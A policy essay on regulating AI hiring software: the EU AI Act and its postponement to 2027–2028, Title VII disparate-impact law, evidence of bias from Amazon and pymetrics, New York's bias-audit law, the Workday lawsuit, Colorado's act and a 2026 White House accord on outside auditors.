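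Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It kept self-assessment for hiring software and included a revised form of the Council's exception for minor uses. However, a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal qualities can't easily qualify for the exception.

Since 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough guide to its capability. The Commission has been able to fine model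 makers since August 2026.

These duties fill the largest gap in the draft that Oliver praised. They also partly answer the industry's objection, because they cover what a company knows about its model and leave most duties about use to others. They do less for artists, because a summary may tell an illustrator that a company trained on a website where her work appears, but it doesn't get her paid.

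### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for hiring tools, the closest match to Oliver's concerns, have still not begun. A few weeks before they were due to start on 2 August 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with those for other stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring. The EU also moved the duties for AI embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made these changes.

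Legislators gave two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how companies should manage quality, and were still working on the rest. Veale and Borgesius had warned that standards committees would have too much power over the law, and it turned out that the committees could also delay it.

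Providers could still comply with the Act without the missing standards, because it lets them show by other means that they meet its requirements. In 2021 the European Commission had called those requirements "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators". But without a standard, a small company has to guess what a regulator will accept, and may pay consultants for help. The absence of national authorities is a better reason for delay, because a rule that nobody enforces burdens only the firms that obey it.

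The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, presents the changes as help for companies that keeps the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. That description is mostly fair. The new law also added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child abuse. But it weakened a duty on companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it. It also moved machinery from the Act's direct scope to the EU's machinery law, a small step toward the sector-by-sector approach that Ozair preferred.

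Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because in her view the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, the same dispute will return in 2027. Civil society groups, by contrast, thought the changes went too far. In November 2025, as drafts of the plan leaked, 127 organisations described the wider package, which also proposed to loosen data protection law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The EU's data protection authorities were more restrained but also expressed concern about postponing the rules for high-risk AI.

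The delay makes it unclear whether a rejected job applicant can use her right to an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. The right applies only if the AI system is high-risk, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A court may have to settle the question.

The exemption for older systems has also become more valuable. The European Parliament and Council of the EU clarified that if a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. Sellers of hiring software now have until December 2027 to qualify. Most will probably want to update their products eventually, but a significant design change triggers the full duties, which gives a company whose tool turns out to be biased a reason to avoid redesigning it.

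## Whether the United States needed new law

Oliver left the American part of his case to the attorney who didn't trust companies to regulate themselves. He was almost certainly Albert Fox Cahn, who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group. Owen told the group's supporters in *Last Week Tonight Today With John Oliver!* that Oliver had cited Cahn on bias in hiring software.

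Cahn said that discrimination by software was already illegal in the United States, but that "you just can't prove it" under existing laws, according to the transcript at Scraps from the Loft.

The main federal law here is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", where a rule that looks neutral screens out one group more than another. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a report for the non-profit Upturn, explains how a disparate-impact case works. The applicant must first show that the employer's practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that another method would have met the employer's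 needs with less harm.

A rejected applicant may never get past the first step of a discrimination claim, because she may not know that software screened her. Even if she does, she knows only her own result, and she needs the results of hundreds of other people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, can demand evidence from an employer, but it usually waits for a complaint and has a long backlog. Rieke and Bogen also doubted that Title VII covered the companies that sell hiring software, and expected those companies to claim trade secrecy.

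Machine learning also makes the employer's defence easier. Under guidelines from 1978, an employer can justify a test by showing that scores correlate with performance at work. A model is trained to find such correlations, and it will find them whether they come from talent or from a manager's habit of giving men better reviews.

### The evidence that hiring software was biased

*Help Wanted* is probably also the report Oliver had in mind when he said most hiring algorithms drift toward bias "by default". Rieke and Bogen said this happens if nobody takes active measures against it, a condition Oliver left out. They based this on a study of products, marketing material and earlier research, and did not test the software. In one of their examples, an employer that wanted staff who would stay longer found that the best predictor was how near they lived to work. This was closely tied to race,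 so deleting race from the data would not have helped. They also thought that some tools, under proper oversight, might improve on the poor record of human recruiters.

Oliver's Amazon example came from a Reuters investigation, which Arab News published as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Starting in 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and place, and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models learned to favour verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon stopped the models from penalising the word "women's", but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

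Oliver left out two details that make the Amazon story less alarming. Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's rankings but never relied on them alone, and the tool was so poor that it often recommended unqualified people. Nobody has shown that any woman was denied a job because of it. According to Rieke and Bogen, the company whose model favoured lacrosse players and people named Jared also caught the fault itself. These stories support Cahn's argument better than the claim of widespread harm. Insiders discovered both faults, and the public heard about Amazon's only because five people talked to a reporter.

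*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), published three years after the broadcast, provides much better evidence. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, so the software dates from the period Cahn was talking about. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random other players. It then used the model to recommend applicants, and employers typically rejected those the model didn't recommend.

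The researchers used the EEOC's usual yardstick, the four-fifths rule:

impact ratio = pass rate of the group ÷ pass rate of the most successful group

A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, provided the gap is too large to be a likely accident. They checked that with

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the pass rate of both groups together. A z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones. The ratio is 0.67 and z is about −2.8, so the gap counts. With 8 of 20 and 12 of 20 the ratio is the same, but z is only −1.3.

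Across all jobs, pymetrics passed 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which would not trigger an inquiry. But American guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this for the 772 positions they could check and found that 10.6 per cent fell below the standard for Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of tests. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. If Black candidates for those positions had passed at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

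The study could count only applicants who had stated their race, about 40 per cent of the total. A low ratio also does not prove illegality, since the employer might show that the games measured something the job needs. People discriminate too. The same paper cites an earlier experiment with fictitious résumés in which employers discriminated against distinctively Black names for 7 per cent of positions, though the two figures measure different things.

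About 10 per cent of people who applied for four jobs through pymetrics failed the screen for all four, a result with no obvious counterpart among human recruiters. On average, the screen for a job rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, so only about 3 per cent (0.418⁴) would have failed all four if the decisions had been independent. The difference arose partly because pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. Title VII cases usually concern one employer's decisions, and repeated rejection by one vendor's models at different companies doesn't fit that pattern well.

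The researchers could establish all this because pymetrics gave them its data under an agreement that it could not veto their findings, whereas an applicant with a grievance has no such agreement.

### What American officials were trying in early 2023

The United States had three approaches to choose from when Oliver spoke. The first relied on voluntary standards. In October 2022 the White House had published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which people should be safe from discriminatory systems, know when an automated system is in use, understand how it affects them, and be able to reach a human. A month before the broadcast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement, had issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Organisations using it would decide who is responsible for the risks, identify them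 in context, measure them and act on them. NIST wanted a framework that both a bank and a hospital could adapt, which is easier to write when compliance is voluntary.

Supporters of such guidance denied that it would hold companies back. CDIA's *Prepared Statements Annotated* (2023) includes testimony to an EEOC hearing on 31 January 2023, in which a witness cited the Blueprint and argued that guardrails "feed further innovation rather than hamper it". The witness said that demands for fairness and openness had already created a field of research and business.

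Other officials preferred to enforce existing laws. Kelley Drye's *The New Regulatory Frontier* (2023) describes EEOC guidance from May 2022 on how disability law applies to hiring software. At the time of the January hearing, the agency's chair, Charlotte Burrows, warned that the stakes were too high to leave the subject to technical experts, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an NPR report. The day after Oliver's broadcast, the Federal Trade Commission warned companies against exaggerating what their AI products could do, which can violate consumer law. Massachusetts' attorney general later took this approach further. OnLabor's *Techwork Apr 18 2024* (2024) explains that the state's guidance treats it as unfair and deceptive to sell an AI system that works in testing but isn't robust enough for real use. That could cover a hiring tool that looked unbiased on sample data but proved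 biased in practice.

In November 2021, New York City's council passed a new binding law, now known as Local Law 144, that requires bias audits of hiring software. Vanian's *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who called it a "big deal" because no American government had tried to regulate such systems before. She wished the audits also covered age and disability. City officials were still writing the rules when Oliver spoke, and enforcement began in July 2023.

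### What happened to New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 appears to address Cahn's concern. An employer that uses covered software must tell applicants so, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish the impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined. A rejected applicant could then see, without suing, how applicants of her sex and race had fared.

Few employers have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

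The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrides other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two companies could use the same program, and one could avoid the law by giving the score the same weight as an interview. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that uses no such software. The paper's title refers to this difficulty.

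Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a year of violations at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, while a discrimination suit can cost far more. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives future plaintiffs the evidence Cahn said they lacked. The law only requires employers to publish the figures; they can keep using a biased tool, and applicants can decide whether to look for work elsewhere.

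Even an honest audit can miss bias, because the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues object that pooling hides differences between jobs. Pymetrics' ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants looks fine in the pooled data.

The city did little to enforce the law. It relied on complaints from applicants, who seldom know what software an employer uses. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in 2025. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. That count suggests that the law could have achieved more if the city had actively looked for violations instead of relying on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased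 risk for employers* (2026) advised clients to prepare for stricter enforcement.

### What plaintiffs have managed to prove

Cahn's claim was too sweeping for the simplest kind of case. In 2023 the EEOC reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. One applicant had exposed the age limit by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. A fixed limit is easy to catch this way, but a model that gives slightly lower scores to many people in one group is harder to catch.

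Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, is a harder test. He sued on 21 February 2023, five days before Oliver's segment. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. In July 2024 the judge let the case go forward on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, so the doubt Rieke and Bogen raised about suing vendors has proved less of an obstacle than it seemed. Foley's *AI Hiring Targeted by Class Action and Proposed Legislation* reports that in May 2025 the court conditionally certified a nationwide group of older workers, which allows others to join the claim. That order did not decide whether the software discriminates. Age is among the characteristics that New York's audits leave out.

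*Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts employment disputes over algorithms by how much of the evidence the complainants could see. Drivers who challenged Uber and Lyft for cutting them off from work saw none and lost, because their contracts sent disputes to private arbitration. The EEOC had full access in the iTutorGroup case and won a settlement. The paper lists Mobley's case, with partial access, as still in progress in March 2026. This fits Cahn's view that evidence is what matters, though access may partly result from having a strong case, which is more likely to survive long enough for a court to order disclosure.

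Three years of litigation have shown that existing law can bring the makers of hiring software into court, but have not produced a ruling on whether Workday's tools are biased. Cahn was right that proof was the weak point, and the remedy is fairly modest. Congress could leave the definition of discrimination alone and require employers to keep records of what their software recommended, test the results for each job and show them to a regulator.

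Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give such cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Title VII has not changed, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have lost the help of the EEOC, the only party that could demand an employer's data before going to court.

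### Colorado and the case against hasty laws

Colorado went much further than New York. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covers systems that make or influence important decisions, including hiring. According to Akerman's *AI in Hiring*, vendors and employers must disclose foreseeable risks, carry out a yearly impact assessment and tell people when a system has contributed to a decision against them. The employer must also document that decision and offer an appeal. The law resembles the EU's treatment of hiring tools but does more for rejected applicants.

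On the day Polis signed the act, he wrote to legislators listing his reservations, and a month later he and two other state leaders promised businesses that they would revise it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. By the end of 2025 critics were citing the act as a failure, although it did not yet apply to any employer.

Bradford Kelley and Andrew Rogers made the fullest version of the criticism that December in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a paper in the Harvard Journal on Legislation's online edition. Kelley is a partner at Littler Mendelson, which represents employers, and Rogers heads the US Labor Department division that enforces wage law. They argue that legislators rush to be seen doing something and produce laws that fail to achieve their aims. Some statutes don't define "AI", and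 they quote a description of New York's as "a toothless flop". They also criticize the Biden administration's agencies, whose guidance, in their view, mostly confirmed that existing law applies to AI without telling employers how. An employer that discriminates is liable whether a manager or a program made the choice, so they doubt that new prohibitions add much. They suggest that Congress override state laws or impose a moratorium on new ones, and they recommend that companies restrain themselves.

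Their account of New York's results agrees with the evidence, but haste doesn't explain those results well. A council member proposed the law in early 2020, and it took effect more than three years later, after two rounds of rule-making and two delays. The civil rights groups that complained of a rushed process said that the council had shut them out and passed a deeply flawed bill. Wright and colleagues found that gaps in the law let employers exempt themselves and that the regulator had to wait for complaints, and a tighter law could fix both problems.

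Kelley and Rogers also say little that Cahn would have disputed, since he agreed that discrimination by software was already illegal. Pointing this out doesn't help a rejected applicant find out whether an employer has broken the law, and Cahn refused to rely on self-restraint. Their point about vague drafting is more useful, because employers can't test for bias properly under a law that doesn't make clear which software it covers.

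In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has since come to support outside scrutiny of AI companies, though by voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, companies signed commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

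In 2023, none of these companies had promised the government an outside auditor by a fixed date, so the accord is progress toward outside scrutiny. It falls short of the compulsion Oliver thought might be necessary, because companies signed voluntarily and can withdraw, and each will choose and pay its own auditor. The accord might have some indirect legal force, since a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out could face a claim for deceiving consumers.

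Its effect also depends on what the auditors examine. An audit of internal controls checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. That is valuable for a laboratory building very powerful models, and it addresses some of the fears behind the 2023 pause letter better than it addresses Cahn's. It will not show whether a screening program passes fewer Black applicants for a particular job. Somebody has to test the employers' own results to find that out. Neither Workday nor pymetrics is among the six signatories.
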